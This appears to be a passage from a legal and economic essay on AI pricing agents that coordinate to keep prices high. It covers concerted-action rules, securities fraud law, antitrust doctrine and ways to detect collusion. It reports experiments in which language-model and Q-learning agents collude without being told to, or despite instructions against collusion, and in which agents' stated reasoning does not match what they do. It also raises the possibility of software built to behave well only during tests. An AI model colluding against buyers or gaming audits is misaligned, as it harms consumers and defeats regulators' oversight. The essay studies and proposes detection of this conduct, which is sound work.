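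None of these definitions fits the three agents any better than section 13(d) does. The UK Code, however, presumes that some people are acting in concert unless they show otherwise, including companies in the same group, a company and its directors, and a fund manager and the funds it controls. If one manager ran all three funds in the example, the UK's Takeover Panel, which enforces the Code, could add their stakes together without examining the agents. The EU directive goes further by deeming companies under common control to be acting in concert and providing no way to rebut this.

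The UK Code also has a presumption based on what shareholders do. If shareholders demand a meeting to vote on a proposal that would give them control of the board, the Takeover Panel presumes that they and their supporters are acting in concert. A similar presumption could cover funds whose agents repeatedly buy in response to each other.

But a presumption only shifts the burden of proof. If the funds could rebut it by showing that they had no understanding, their agents' logs would help them, just as logs would help the two sellers in the pricing example. The presumption would mainly catch funds that kept no logs or were hiding an understanding. To cover the funds' agents, lawmakers would have to make the presumption impossible to rebut or stop requiring an understanding.

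Either change would be hard to justify for takeovers. Existing presumptions mostly rely on relationships that make cooperation likely, whereas unrelated funds often buy the same shares because they have read the same news. Mistakes would also be expensive. If three funds that each held 11% of a £1 billion company were wrongly treated as a group, they would have to offer about £670 million for the rest. A presumption makes more sense for disclosure, where an innocent fund would only have to file a form, as long as the filing did not also trigger rules like section 16.

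### Fraud without a false statement

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under section 10(b), is the main US rule against securities fraud. In Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder (1976), the president of a small brokerage had persuaded customers to invest in accounts that didn't exist. The customers sued the firm's auditors for negligently failing to discover the fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because section 10(b) covers "manipulative or deceptive" conduct, which suggests deliberate wrongdoing. A private plaintiff must therefore prove scienter. The Court left open whether recklessness could be enough, and federal appeals courts have generally accepted that it can.

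Since 2007, plaintiffs in private lawsuits have also had to begin by alleging facts that make an inference of scienter at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. A manager who told an agent to make a profit, and knew nothing about how it did so, has a fairly good innocent explanation.

But a claim against the three funds would usually fail before a court considered anyone's state of mind. Suppose a pension fund sells shares to the agents on day 12, the price then rises, and the pension fund sues. It must show that the agents or their owners deceived it, but they told it nothing. In Chiarella v. United States (1980), an employee at a financial printing company worked out the names of takeover targets from confidential documents and bought shares in them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction under Rule 10b-5 because he had no duty to tell the sellers what he knew. The defence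 is even stronger here, because the agents used only public information.

The same reasoning can protect a fund that copies a wrongdoer. Suppose one agent trades on merger plans that its owner has stolen, and the fund's agent notices the buying and copies it. The first agent's owner may be guilty of insider trading, but the fund has received no tip and breached no duty.

A failure to disclose a group probably isn't enough for a private claim either. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that leaving out required information does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 about misleading statements unless it makes one of the defendant's statements misleading. A fund that files nothing has made no statement, so its managers' state of mind would become important only if the fund belonged to a group and filed a form falsely claiming to act alone.

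In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhuri proposes a sliding scale of liability for AI systems. A company that let an autonomous system prepare the documents for a share offering without meaningful safeguards would be strictly liable for errors. If people closely supervised an AI system that helped draft routine disclosures, plaintiffs would still have to prove scienter. The proposal could help investors who relied on an agent's false statement, but it would not help the pension fund, because the three agents wrote nothing.

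## Why tacit coordination has been lawful, and whether the reasons hold for software

Scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether US courts should punish tacit coordination, in which sellers keep prices high just by watching each other, and courts have mostly chosen not to. Their reasons concern what can be proved in court and what a court can order. Both reasons assume that people set the prices, and they apply only partly to software.

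### Turner, Posner and Kaplow

In a 1962 article, Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that a seller with few rivals behaves just as rationally as a seller with many. Both choose the most profitable price for the market they are in. The seller with few rivals "simply takes one more factor into account", as Sethi quotes Turner, which is how the others will react. In a market of 100 equal sellers, a firm that cuts its price and doubles its output takes about 1% of each rival's sales. In a market of three, it takes half of each rival's sales, and the rivals will respond. An order against tacit collusion would have to require each firm to set its price as though its rivals would not respond, and Turner thought no firm could really obey it.

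Richard Posner, then a law professor and later a federal judge, disagreed in 1969. He argued that having few sellers does not automatically produce a high price, because each seller must also choose to restrict its output, and that the law can punish voluntary conduct. He compared tacit collusion to a newspaper advertisement offering $10 for the return of a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer by doing so, and a seller can likewise accept a rival's offer by restricting its own output. The two-firm example supports Posner's claim about market structure, because a price of 10 is as stable there as a price of 20.

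Posner's reasoning in his 2015 opinion in the text-message case was closer to Turner's. He asked how a seller could know what to charge if tacit collusion were illegal, and warned that antitrust law would come to resemble public utility regulation. The law professor Keith Hylton finds that the article and the opinion suggest very different approaches to enforcement. The opinion doesn't prove that Posner changed his mind, because an appeals judge has to follow the Supreme Court, but his worry about regulating prices doesn't depend on precedent.

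In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing*, Kaplow (2013) would ask whether sellers coordinated to raise prices, and treat any messages as evidence of that. He rejects the usual focus on how they reached a high price. Economists use the same theory for a secret cartel as for two firms that have never spoken, because a cartel can't enforce its deal in court either. The condition dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/N, for example, doesn't depend on whether the sellers talked. The harm depends on how far the price rises and for how long.

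A decent reply to Kaplow is that a ban on talking could prevent a lot of harm even though communication does not appear in the formula. The theory shows which prices are stable, but not how sellers settle on one of them, and talking is probably the easiest way for people to do that. This reply is weaker for software, because pricing agents have reached high prices in simulated markets without talking.

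### What a high price can prove

Parallel price increases are often innocent. Posner gave the example of a raw material that becomes more expensive. Every manufacturer that uses it raises prices, and each knows the others have too, but none has moved from a competitive price to a monopoly price.

It can be clear that a price is not competitive but unclear how the sellers reached it. In the 1946 tobacco case, as Sethi describes it, three companies with about 90% of the market all moved to a list price of $6.85 per thousand cigarettes on the same day, although their costs had been falling. Turner thought any economist worthy of the name would call their pricing noncompetitive. But three companies might have done the same thing just by watching each other.

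Kaplow (2011), in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*, identifies a "paradox of proof" in a law that requires proof of communication: a coordinated price is weaker evidence that sellers talked in the markets where coordination is more common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that out of 100 markets with two sellers and visible prices, 60 coordinate silently and 10 through secret talks. Out of 100 markets with ten sellers and private discounts, 1 coordinates silently and 9 through secret talks. If a court finds a coordinated price, the chance that the sellers talked is one in seven in a two-seller market and nine in ten in a ten-seller market. Yet buyers are overcharged seven times as often in the two-seller markets.

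If pricing agents make silent coordination easier, high prices will become more common, but a high price will be weaker evidence of a secret deal.

The paradox depends on silent coordination being common where conditions favour it. If sellers nearly always have to talk to coordinate, a coordinated price is good evidence that they did. But as Kaplow points out, a separate search for communication would then add little. Posner similarly wrote in 2001, in a passage Kaplow quotes, that if the economic evidence establishes collusive pricing, it is "a detail" whether the sellers communicated.

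### What a court could order

A court that wanted to stop tacit coordination directly could order firms to hide their prices, or it could set the prices itself. Hiding prices would hurt the people the law is meant to protect. When customers sued petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard, the stations asked whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices, and the court agreed that this would make no sense. If a court set prices in a real market, a judge would have to keep revising the order, because costs change and products differ. Setting prices is easy in the two-firm example because the competitive price is always 10.

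Kaplow answers that a large enough fine for coordinated pricing would make a lower price more profitable, so nobody would have to order a firm to act irrationally. Courts would need to estimate the competitive price to set the fine, but they have the same difficulty with an ordinary cartel. Kaplow also considers the objection that two firms should be allowed to charge a high price because a single monopolist lawfully may, but that argument would also legalise cartels.

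Penalties don't fully resolve Posner's later question about what price is safe. If a firm can be fined for charging 20, it will want to know whether it can also be fined for charging 15 or 12. Its lawyers may tell it to keep its price well below any that might look suspicious, or to stop watching competitors. Kaplow accepts that fear of mistaken penalties could discourage useful conduct and thinks this concern should be central to designing the rule.

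### Sethi's case for treating software differently

Sethi accepts most of the traditional defence of human tacit collusion but argues that it fails for pricing software. The argument has five steps.

1. Sellers who reward and punish each other through prices are acting together. Turner and Posner both accepted this.
2. The law tolerates their conduct because it is a reasonable restraint of trade. Public prices are useful to buyers, and no practical order could stop the coordination without losing that benefit.
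3. Software makes the coordination easier to prove, because experts can read a program's rules or test how it responds to a rival.
4. Software also makes an order practical. A court can forbid the features that support collusion and leave the useful ones alone, which Harrington had argued are largely distinct.
5. Choosing a collusive program is therefore an avoidable act with little benefit to buyers, and a court may infer a "tacit agreement" from it.

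Sethi proposes that courts use a shortened form of the rule of reason. Once a plaintiff shows that a program followed a collusive strategy, the firm would have to justify using it.

Courts have sometimes acted against conduct that falls short of an explicit promise. In a 1979 case, an estate agent near Washington announced at a dinner for competitors that the firm's commission would rise from 6% to 7%, and claimed not to care what the others did. Several of them then raised their commissions too, and an appeals court upheld their convictions. In the 1990s the Justice Department sued airlines that used a shared database to announce future fare increases. Travellers could not yet buy tickets at the new fares, and an airline could postpone an increase until its rivals matched it. The settlement banned most of these announcements but let airlines keep publishing the fares they actually charged.

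In both cases the sellers did something besides charging a price, and a court could forbid it without depriving customers of anything useful. Sethi thinks a collusive pricing program is similar. The comparison is fairly convincing if someone wrote the program to reward price increases and punish cuts, since a firm can easily write different instructions.

But harmful and useful features are not always separate. Sethi's examples of clearly collusive rules include one that sets a firm's price at 0.998 times its rival's. If both firms in the example used that rule, and neither would sell below cost, the price would fall from 20 to 10 in about 350 steps, which takes less than six hours at one step a minute. The same rule could keep prices high if the rival's program accounted for the fact that any cut would be followed at once, and if customers did not all switch shops to save 0.2%. So the rule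 can lead to fierce competition with one rival and high prices with another, and an expert who reads only one firm's code can't tell which will happen.

*New Technologies, Old Assumptions* (Fisher, 2026) discusses pricing tools that competitors share. Fisher, a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, argues that courts have made tacit agreements too hard to prove because they assume that cartels are unstable and that firms in concentrated markets seldom collude. Fisher says software makes coordination more stable, so courts should worry less about punishing innocent firms and more about missing guilty ones. Fisher would let courts ban the shared use of a tool that keeps prices above the competitive level.

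Banning the shared tool would be simpler than controlling prices, because the court would only have to name the tool and could leave prices to the firms. The court would still need to estimate the competitive price to know whether the ban was justified. Fisher's proposal also would not cover the two-firm example, where each firm has its own agent and there is no shared tool to ban.

### Whether this is still an agreement

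Sethi takes the definition of a tacit agreement from Page's *Tacit Agreement Under Sherman Act Section 1* (2017). But Page writes that "mere interdependence", which is how the Martha's Vineyard petrol stations described their conduct, is not an agreement. Sethi's theory therefore depends on treating the choice of software as more than interdependence.

The word "agreement" can probably cover tacit coordination by some firms. Turner saw no linguistic reason to exclude sellers who signal their agreement through their actions. If two managers each tell an agent to follow price rises and punish discounts, and each knows the other has done the same, it is not absurd to call this a shared scheme.

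The argument is much weaker for two managers who asked only for profit. Posner's lost-dog comparison doesn't support it, because neither manager in the example knows that anyone has made an offer, and someone who returns a dog without having heard of the reward usually has no contract with the owner.

Precedent is also a problem. Sethi quotes a 2010 Third Circuit opinion that gives two reasons for leaving conscious parallelism alone: it doesn't count as an agreement under the Sherman Act, and courts have no good remedy for it. Software might provide a remedy, but a remedy wouldn't make the conduct an agreement. Sethi answers that the Supreme Court has told courts to look at economic substance instead of form. The Court has said that many times, but mostly to decide whether a restraint was reasonable or whether two parties were really independent, not to find an agreement between firms that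 had only watched each other.

A wider definition could also affect criminal cases, because the Sherman Act uses the same words for civil and criminal liability. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for conduct that is illegal per se, though the statute doesn't require this. Under that policy, Sethi's shortened review would keep most of these cases civil.

### Strategies that nobody chose

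Sethi's argument is weakest when an agent learns a harmful strategy that nobody foresaw. Sethi replies that antitrust liability does not depend on intent. Firms are already liable for what their employees do, and making them liable for their software would give them a reason to test it.

But Sethi also says a tacit agreement involves an intentional and avoidable step beyond interdependence. A manager who buys a pricing agent intends to get a useful, lawful tool, and the harmful strategy may not appear until the agent competes with a particular rival. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, a language model raised prices far less when paired with a Q-learner that had stopped learning than with another patient language model. A firm that had tested its agent against that Q-learner would have found almost nothing wrong.

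This excuse gets weaker once the price has doubled and stayed there, so the argument is stronger against a firm that keeps a harmful agent than against one that installs it. But the complaint is then really that the firm was careless, and a rule against carelessness would apply whether or not the firm's conduct counted as an agreement.

Sethi's theory also doesn't cover some agents that cost buyers just as much. It depends on finding rewards and punishments, and many language-model agents don't punish price cuts. If two agents keep their prices at 20 because neither tries undercutting the other, a court applying Sethi's test might not condemn them.

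### The cost of mistakes

Defenders of current law often compare the costs of different kinds of mistake. Suppose a court condemns a program, and let p be the chance that the program really is collusive. Let H be the harm from leaving a collusive program alone and C the harm from banning a good one. Ignoring the cost of the lawsuit, the ban is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C

In the two-firm example, H is 1,000 a day, counting only what buyers overpay. If banning a good program would cost buyers 200 a day, the court should ban a program only if it thinks the chance that the program is bad is more than one in six. If banning a good program would cost them 1,000 a day, the chance should be more than one in two.

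Frank Easterbrook, a judge and antitrust scholar, argued in 1984 that courts should err towards leniency, because a high price they wrongly tolerate attracts new sellers who bring it down, while a mistaken ban can last for decades. This argument is weak in the two-firm example, where no new seller can enter. Fisher also points to evidence that cartels in concentrated markets can last a long time. But where entry is easy, waiting to intervene may do very little harm.

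The International Center for Law & Economics raised a similar concern in the Atlantic City case when it asked about petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas. A legal rule that covered them could make ordinary business tools risky. Sethi replies to a version of this objection about binoculars. They only help a seller see a rival's price, while a pricing algorithm also contains rules for responding to it. This answers the objection about binoculars well, but it works poorly for spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet with a pricing formula also contains such a rule, and even some very simple rules are unlawful under Sethi's own theory.

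Pricing software can also help buyers. Research on US apartments by Calder-Wang and Kim suggests that it makes rents respond faster to market conditions, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. Sethi reports that the same research found higher rents and lower occupancy where more landlords used the software. Sethi's claim that courts could act against collusive algorithms without any error costs is therefore too strong. Courts would probably make few mistakes under a narrow rule against programs with explicit instructions to punish discounts, but they would make many more under a rule against any agent that might learn to do so.

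### Orders for firms that share data

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, announced in November 2025, is a detailed attempt to control pricing software without controlling prices. RealPage may train its models on landlords' private data only if it is at least 12 months old. The company may not use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and its models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The settlement also provides for a court-appointed monitor.

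These terms should make it harder for landlords to coordinate through each other's current data. But Sethi, following Harrington, argues that a shared supplier doesn't need to pool private data to raise prices. It can recommend a small increase to every client at once, check each client's own sales, and repeat until profits stop rising. The Justice Department had described an older RealPage product, which used public data, as an acceptable alternative, and RealPage's lawyer thanked the department for approving the company's product changes as legal.

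The two firms in the example would comply with all these terms from the first day. Their agents use no private data from competitors, so a monitor could find no breach even though the price stayed at 20.

A stricter order might stop agents from using rivals' past prices, which is one of Sethi's proposals for learning programs. Some evidence suggests this could help, since prices rose much less when Keppo and colleagues hid one agent's past prices from the other. But in the two-firm example, an agent whose sales suddenly drop to nothing can guess that its rival has undercut it. The order also wouldn't stop a program that copies only its rival's current price, because that takes no memory. Hiding current prices too would stop an agent from deliberately undercutting its rival.

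Sethi also suggests building the expected fine into the reward a program learns from. This could suit a firm that trains its own Q-learning program. A firm that rents a ready-made language model usually can't retrain it that way, so it would have to rely on written instructions or someone else's enforcement.

### An instruction compared with enforcement

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared these two approaches in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products and repeatedly chose how much of each to make. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product. The researchers used three models, in same-model and mixed pairs, and ran each of three conditions 90 times.

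One condition had no rule. In another, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that someone might monitor the firm's decisions. In the third, a separate program monitored the market for signs of coordination and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Each firm saw its own status and its rival's in every round.

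| | No rule | Written instruction | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written instruction made little difference overall, though its effect varied by model. The average score for two Grok-4 Fast firms fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while the score for two GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini not to collude lowered its prices almost to cost. The two experiments used different wording, and firms set prices in one and quantities in the other. A model may also be more likely to classify a high price as collusion than to classify a decision to specialise that way. A court could not assume that an instruction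 that worked in one market would work in another.

Outside enforcement worked much better, and in roughly the way Kaplow's reply to Turner would predict. Penalties made coordination less profitable without anyone ordering the firms to ignore each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express this as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is now the chance that coordination leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from coordinating. In the pricing example, each firm earns an extra 500 a day by coordinating. If the chance of a penalty is one in ten, the penalty for each day at a price of 20 must be at least 5,000.

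The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The enforcement program punished firms for specialisation and market concentration, the same two things the collusion score measured, and its notices included instructions to diversify. The score does not measure what buyers paid, and the lower profits partly reflect the fines. Some specialisation is also efficient, since at least one firm could make one product for $40 and the other for $50. The study allowed for this by comparing each result with a calculated competitive outcome. A real regulator would have to estimate that outcome, and so would face part of the difficulty that led courts to avoid regulating prices.

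The program also had to intervene often. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. Enforcement this frequent is easy in a simulation, and a large online marketplace could perhaps do something similar by requiring sellers to accept it. But a US court could not impose such a system on the two firms charging 20 without first finding that they had broken the law.

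## Proving coordination from behaviour

The enforcement program in that experiment had complete information about its market, but an investigator looking into the two firms that charge 20 would start with little more than their posted prices. In an ordinary cartel case, the investigator would then look for messages between the firms. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) points out that this traditional approach fails for pricing algorithms because it relies on finding explicit collusion.

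An investigator can study behaviour, first in market data that anyone can collect and then, using legal powers, in the firms' own programs and records. The available tests measure different things, so a firm can fail one and pass another.

### Screens of market data

A screen is a statistical check that flags suspicious patterns for further inquiry. It needs prices from many markets over some months, and it works better with data on costs and sales. The investigator looks for patterns that would be unusual under competition, such as prices that stay fixed while costs move, or margins that jump for no visible reason.

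Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms when coordination is rare. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, of which 20 are coordinated. The screen catches 90% of the coordinated markets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 18 coordinated markets and 49 innocent ones, so only 18 of its 67 flags are right, or 27%. In general,

share of flags that are right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

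where b is the share of markets that are coordinated, s is the share of those that the screen catches, and f is the false alarm rate.

The authority could do better by screening only markets with two or three sellers and visible prices. If 20% of those markets were coordinated, 82% of the ones the same screen flagged would be coordinated. But nobody knows the share for markets with AI agents. A second screen would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would cut the 67 flagged markets to about 16 coordinated ones and two or three innocent ones. In practice, two screens that use the same prices will often make the same mistakes.

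Tran and Yu found that testing for coordination by checking whether each firm's price follows its rival's can produce both false positives and false negatives. An agent that they told to care only about current profit still tended to follow its rival's last price, which looks like punishment but isn't. Some pairs of trained agents would have matched any price cut, but each firm charged the same price in nearly every period, so the data contained no cuts for a screen to find.

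*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a more demanding test that Chassang and others developed for procurement auctions. It checks whether a firm could have held any beliefs that would make its bids competitive. Failing this test is stronger evidence than an odd-looking price pattern, but the test requires every firm's bidding history and a good model of the market.

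A flagged market is a good reason to ask the firms what software they use and when they adopted it.

### Before and after the software

An investigator who knows when each firm adopted the software can compare its margins before and after, then subtract the change at similar firms that didn't adopt it. If adopters' margins rose from 8 cents a litre to 11 while other stations' margins rose from 8 to 9, the estimated effect is 2 cents. The study of German petrol stations used a more careful version of this method. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) cites similar research that links shared rental-pricing software to higher rents during economic recoveries.

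A positive result suggests that the software raised margins but, as with the German study, doesn't show how it did so.

Such a study can overstate the effect if firms tend to adopt the software when they expect their margins to rise anyway. It can also understate the effect if the software raises margins only when every seller in a market uses it. If a third of sellers in two-seller markets adopt it at random, two thirds of adopters will face a rival without it, and the average effect across all adopters will be only a third of the effect in markets where both sellers use it. The investigator should therefore compare markets by how many of their sellers have adopted the software.

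Language models make the method harder to use, partly because little field data exists so far. Keppo and colleagues add that even good field data would rarely let researchers vary one difference between firms at a time, as they can in an experiment. The adoption date is also less meaningful, because a firm can rewrite its agent's instructions at any time and the provider can replace the underlying model. But a model replacement could sometimes help an investigator. If a provider moves all its customers to a new model on the same day, the date doesn't depend on conditions in any one market, so a sudden change in margins is easier to attribute to the model.

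### Reading the code

An investigator with access to a firm's program can look for rules that react to rivals' prices. A line that makes the program charge 10 for two weeks whenever the rival's price falls below 18 would be very strong evidence that the program punishes discounts, and the investigator could ask who wrote it and why. Other rules are harder to interpret because their effect may depend on the other firm's program, as with the rule that sets a price at 0.998 times the rival's.

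Hartline and colleagues point out that this approach needs expensive experts and can expose trade secrets, and that the code of a program built on a neural network reveals little about how the program will behave.

Even a very small learned program can be unreadable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market. Each trained program is a list of which of 15 prices to charge after each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices. Anyone can print the whole list, but it looked like random speckle when the researchers drew it as a coloured grid. Two punishing rules that they wrote by hand in the same format showed up as clean bands, so the format could express a readable rule even though learning didn't produce one.

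The readable part of an agent built on a language model is mostly its instructions. An instruction to punish discounts would be useful evidence, but the absence of one shows little, because agents in several experiments kept prices high without it.

The investigator could run the program on invented inputs instead of reading it. But Hartline and colleagues note that such tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and that the test inputs may differ from those in real use. With two firms and 15 prices, a program that remembers one period can face 225 situations, one that remembers two can face 50,625, and one that remembers three can face more than 11 million. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested saw the last 100 periods. A firm might also design its program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with the emissions of its diesel cars.

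Eschenbaum and Meylahn test a frozen copy of each program in every situation, which is feasible when there are few of them. They record the price it would charge and map where each situation leads next. In a competitive example with three prices, all nine situations lead straight to the low price. In a collusive one, most lead first to the low price and then back up to a high one. Among Q-learning programs, some features of the map, such as how many routes pass through the same point, correlated fairly strongly with how far profits exceeded the competitive level (0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value). The method requires no data on costs or demand.

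However, the method can miss punishments that last forever, because prices never recover afterwards. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 cases that it would treat as competitive also contained a high price protected by the threat of a permanent price war.

### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu's test measures how a rival would respond to a price cut that never happened. It needs working copies of both firms' agents, including their past prices and notes, and a simulation of how customers respond to prices.

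Suppose both firms charge 1.81. The investigator copies the market at that moment, makes one firm in the copy charge 1.63 for a single period, and lets both versions continue. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has followed the whole cut, which Tran and Yu record as a response of 1. Both versions use the same random draws, so any difference between them comes from the forced cut.

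Even a rival that maximises only today's profit will follow 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut in this market, lowering its price to between 1.73 and 1.76. Tran and Yu therefore call a response punishment only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable. The Q-learning programs responded by 1.30 times the cut. A rival that responded this strongly to the cut from 1.81 would lower its price to about 1.58, below that of the firm that cut first.

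| Agent | Price level | Response to a cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | High | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | Monopoly price | 1.72 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | About competitive | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its price | Above monopoly | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that cheats | Above monopoly | 1.00 | No |
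| gpt-oss-20b, not trained further | Near competitive | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, not trained further | High in 2 of 8 runs | 1.01 | Unclear |

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B are small open models from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-20b is an open model from OpenAI. Each row for a trained model describes one training run.

The two trained models that priced above the monopoly level both charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit when paired with copies of themselves. One had learned not to undercut a rival that copied its price, but it did nothing when a rival undercut it. The other had learned to match a rival's price cuts. An investigator who saw only prices and profits could not tell the two pairs apart.

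The matching behaviour was also fragile, making a 10% price cut unprofitable in only four of the nine training runs. In a later experiment, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. None of these models learned on its own to fight the costly price war that would have stopped the cheater. In each of the nine training runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely to learn that it would pay.

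The agents' written responses were a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate against price cuts. Some of the open models also mentioned them, in up to 16% of responses, but none retaliated. Mentions of price wars in a firm's logs therefore justify running the test but can't replace it.

The test can miss punishment because it forces only a brief price cut. An agent that ignores a one-day discount but responds to a lasting one would seem harmless.

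A recovery in prices after a forced cut is weak evidence of a plan to discourage discounts if prices also recover from other disturbances. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a one-period cut and confirmed that it lost money in 92% of their pairs. But when they forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price still fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and then both prices recovered as they had after a cut. In about nine pairs out of ten, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same outcome.

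They also calculated each firm's most profitable deviation, assuming it knew exactly how its rival would respond and could keep adjusting its price. This raised the firm's profit by 17.5% on average, or by 10.4% in five pairs trained until the programs' behaviour had settled. So a one-day discount against these Q-learners was unprofitable, but a firm could still profit by undercutting them in other ways. The researchers think the high prices lasted because the programs never tried those ways.

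Tran and Yu would still call this enforcement, because they count any strong response that makes the cut unprofitable, whatever rule produced it. The disagreement is partly about how to define enforcement, and the 17.5% figure is a demanding standard because no real firm knows its rival's program that well. But an investigator should report the narrower finding, that a short price cut would have lost money. Forcing a price rise as well takes little extra work and helps show what kind of rule an agent follows. For example, the model that had learned to match cuts also followed rises.

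The investigator must also test copies of the actual pair of agents together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and stopped them from learning further, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. An authority that tested each firm's agent against its own standard opponent might clear both, even though they keep prices high when they compete with each other.

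Keppo and colleagues argue that measuring outcomes is the only feasible way to diagnose collusion by language models, because nobody can fully explain how these models reach their decisions. The forced cut partly answers this argument, since it measures behaviour without needing such an explanation, but an investigator must have copies of the agents to use it. An investigator who can't get copies may have to rely on outcomes. Tran and Yu suggest rebuilding the market in a simulation or comparing real price cuts across similar markets, though either would give less precise results.

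Even a clear positive result might not help a plaintiff under the Sherman Act, because each firm could then explain its high price as self-interest.

### Regret tests

Regret is how much more a party could have earned in hindsight by following a different rule against the same history. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose checking it in the data that a firm's pricing program records while it runs. Their measure is calibrated regret. For each price that the firm used, the investigator finds the replacement that would have earned the most on the days when the firm charged that price. The gains from all the replacements, divided by the number of days, are the regret:

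regret = (1/T) × Σₚ max_q Σₜ [(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)]

Here T is the number of days, c is the firm's cost, and xₜ(q) is how much it would have sold on day t at price q. The inner sum covers the days when the firm charged p.

Suppose one of the two firms, with a cost of 10, has the following three days. Prices are whole numbers, and the cheaper firm sells all 100 units.

| Day | Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Profit with 19 in place of 20 |
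|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 500 | 900 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | | | 900 | 1,300 |

Replacing a price of 20 with 19 would have gained 400. No replacement for 12 would have helped, since 13 would have split the buyers and earned only 150. The regret is therefore 400/3, or about 133 a day.

A simpler measure compares the firm's total earnings with what it would have earned from the best single price. In this example the firm passes, because charging 19 every day would have earned 900 on the first day and nothing afterwards, the same as its actual total. A firm that knows when demand or competition will be weak can do well on average while declining to compete on the other days, so Hartline, Long and Zhang require calibrated regret.

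In the original two-firm example, where both firms charge 20 every day, each has a regret of almost 500 a day. They would fail the test even if each agent would have punished a price cut within a day, because the calculation leaves the rival's prices unchanged. This is why the test catches tacit coordination and why adopting it would be a large change in the law. To pass, a firm must price roughly as though its rival would not respond, and Turner thought no court could sensibly order that. Pricing programs that do this already exist, so firms could at least obey such an order.

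The test is hard to apply mainly because nobody observes what the firm would have sold at other prices. In the 2024 version, the firm's program must choose prices partly at random, with some chance of charging each allowed price. If it charges 19 on one day in a hundred, the investigator multiplies the sales on that day by 100 and counts zero for the other days. Over a long enough period, this gives the right average for sales at 19. The investigator therefore needs the prices, the sales and the probability of each price, but not the rival's prices or the program's code.

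Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that a firm try every price. For a price the firm never tried, their test assumes the highest sales the data allow. Customers don't buy more when a price rises, so this is the sales figure at the nearest lower price the firm did try. If there isn't one, the test assumes that every buyer would have bought. The investigator then calculates regret for each cost the firm might plausibly have, takes the lowest figure, adds a margin for error and compares the total with a threshold.

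This protects buyers from a firm that hides evidence by never experimenting, but some competitive firms would fail the test. A firm that always charged 20 would fail because the test assumes it could have sold 100 units at 19. A firm that always charged 12 and sold 100 units would also fail, because the test assumes it could have sold as many at 20. To pass, a firm has to keep trying other prices, and the test doesn't settle whether the law should put that burden on it.

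The result also depends heavily on the cost the investigator assumes. If one of the two firms charging 20 could persuade the investigator that its cost was 19, its regret would fall from almost 500 a day to almost 50, because slightly undercutting its rival would earn almost 100 a day instead of 50. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found a similar problem in a simulation. A Q-learning program with a true cost of 0.1 had an estimated regret of 0.012, but only 0.003 if the investigator allowed for a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail at the higher regret and pass at the lower one. Accounting records might narrow the range of plausible costs, though firms can argue about how to divide shared costs among products.

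A reliable result may also need an enormous amount of data. Suppose a firm uses ten prices equally often, the threshold is 5% of the largest possible revenue per period, and the investigator wants to be right 95% of the time. The refined version's formula then requires about 80 million prices, which would take roughly 150 years to collect at one a minute. If the firm uses its rarest price only 1% of the time, the number rises to almost 7 billion. These are worst-case guarantees, and the simulation used a million periods, but even a million prices would take nearly two years to collect at one a minute. The test therefore suits busy online markets much better than petrol stations.

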